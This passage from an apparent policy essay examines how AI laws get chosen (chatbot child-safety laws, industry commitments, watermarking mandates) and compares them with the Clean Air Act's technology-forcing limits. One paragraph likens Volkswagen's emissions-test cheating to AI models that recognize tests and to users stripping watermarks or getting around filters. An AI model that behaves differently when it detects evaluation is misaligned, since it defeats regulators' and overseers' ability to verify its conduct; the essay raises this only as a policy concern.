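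The chatbot laws are a good test of the political explanation. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding over burdensome AI laws, but exempted child safety laws. Over the next six months 14 states passed laws on companion chatbots, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which the order did not exempt, almost disappeared. Brennen thinks the order influenced which subjects states chose, though child safety would have attracted attention anyway.

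Political risk and publicity about teenagers' deaths explain such a fast change better than any new confidence in a technique does. Nothing researchers learned about crisis filters or bias audits in those months could explain it.

Companies also helped to choose the measures. In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external testing before release, and "robust technical mechanisms" (quoted in Scientific American), such as watermarks, to tell users which content comes from AI. Biden's executive order in October covered both subjects. The White House negotiated the list, so it is unclear who first suggested each item. But legislators who copied it could expect less resistance from the industry.

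Later laws fit this explanation. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier models and found that modest state rules resembling industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. Illinois's audit requirement goes beyond what California and New York demand, but the bill still had industry support. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI endorsed it after opposing similar bills.

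Companies also have more opportunities to make their case in Congress. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 13% in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37% in the current one, while academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. Industry still has competition from civil society groups and other witnesses, who make up 38%.

A company may support a measure without acting on it. OpenAI signed the 2023 commitments but withheld its text watermark until 2026. According to Fábrega and colleagues, one of its reported reasons was that marking text might reduce the use of ChatGPT. Such a promise is a good example of symbolic compliance, because the company gets credit immediately but gives up little until a law enforces the promise.

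Political convenience and company influence therefore explain what lawmakers choose to regulate at least as well as mistaken beliefs do. These explanations can also overlap. If companies present a technique as ready and legislators believe them, lobbying causes the mistaken belief.

### The Clean Air Act and technology-forcing

The best defence of laws that demand more than a technique can deliver is that they make companies develop the technology. The standard example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress wrote the limits for cars into the statute instead of leaving them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than the 1970 standards allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. No carmaker could meet these limits when Congress passed the act.

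A manufacturer couldn't sell a model until the EPA had certified it based on emissions tests, and it could be fined up to $10,000 for each car it sold illegally. Companies could ask for a one-year delay, but they had to show they had tried in good faith to comply and that the technology wasn't available.

The carmakers did get delays, and Congress later relaxed some of the limits. The full cut in unburned fuel came with the 1980 models, and the original target for nitrogen oxides came only in the 1990s. Even so, the law achieved most of what Congress wanted. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and emissions per car fell sharply.

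| Law | Measurable limit | Date for reaching it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, new cars | 90% cut | 1975 and 1976 models | Tests before sale; up to $10,000 per car |
| California's marking law | None | None | Lawsuits; $5,000 per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | None | None | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | Lawsuits by the attorney general, but no routine checks |
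| New York City's Local Law 144 | A required calculation, but no minimum result | None | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation, mainly after complaints |

The AI laws in the table all have starting dates, but none sets a date by which a technique must perform better. The European fines are large enough to worry any company, so the main gap in the European rules is the lack of a limit to enforce. The laws also differ in who must prove that a requirement can't be met. A carmaker had to convince the EPA, whereas a company that must mark its output "as far as technically feasible" can decide for itself what is feasible until an authority challenges it.

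A comparable rule for text watermarks might require that by 2029, detectors find 90% of marked 400-token passages after someone has replaced a tenth of the words, with no more than 1% false alarms. OpenAI's detector found 66% under those conditions in the company's own tests, so the target would be demanding but conceivable. Nemecek and colleagues say an agreed test has to come first, because a rule can't refer to a benchmark that doesn't exist.

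Vague mandates can still force companies to act. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text watermarks only when Article 50 required them, although OpenAI had built one years earlier. Bringing the technique into use was an achievement, and wide use may reveal faults that lead to better versions. But Article 50 set no particular level of robustness for companies to aim for.

Even a precise limit can be evaded. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Investigators found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI regulators face a similar problem with models that recognize tests, and they also face users who remove watermarks and get around filters.

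### Rejecting a technique because it is imperfect

Legislators can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a technique because it sometimes fails. In the example of the 1,000 cases, legislators who considered the filter useless and adopted nothing in its place would allow 300 cases it could have prevented, nearly as many as the 350 allowed by overrating it.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that watermarks can reduce the problem of deceptive content but can't eliminate it. He compared watermarking to locking a front door, which adds protection even though a burglar can break the door down.

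Lawmakers can underrate a technique by confusing it with a weaker one. In 2023 Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 12 tools that try to recognize AI-written text without a watermark. The best identified less than 80% of it correctly, and many did about as well as guessing. A legislator who concluded that "AI detection doesn't work" might also reject watermarks for pictures and video, which survived nearly every ordinary edit in the small test by Nemecek and colleagues. They criticize current laws but conclude that watermarking isn't too fragile to regulate.

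Officials can also underrate a technique because of a single failure, as the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 may show.

Lawmakers who rely on old evidence can overrate or underrate a technique. Several of the federal measures that Hung and colleagues studied took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. A technique may become useful, or stop being useful, between the experts' testimony and the law taking effect. ARI wants any federal law on frontier models to let an agency update the law's requirements, because Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most members agree on the change.

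Underrating a technique is also harder to notice afterwards than overrating it. A journalist can show that a watermark failed by publishing a picture that lost it, but if a legislature decides against watermarks, nobody can identify the people whom a label would have kept from being deceived.
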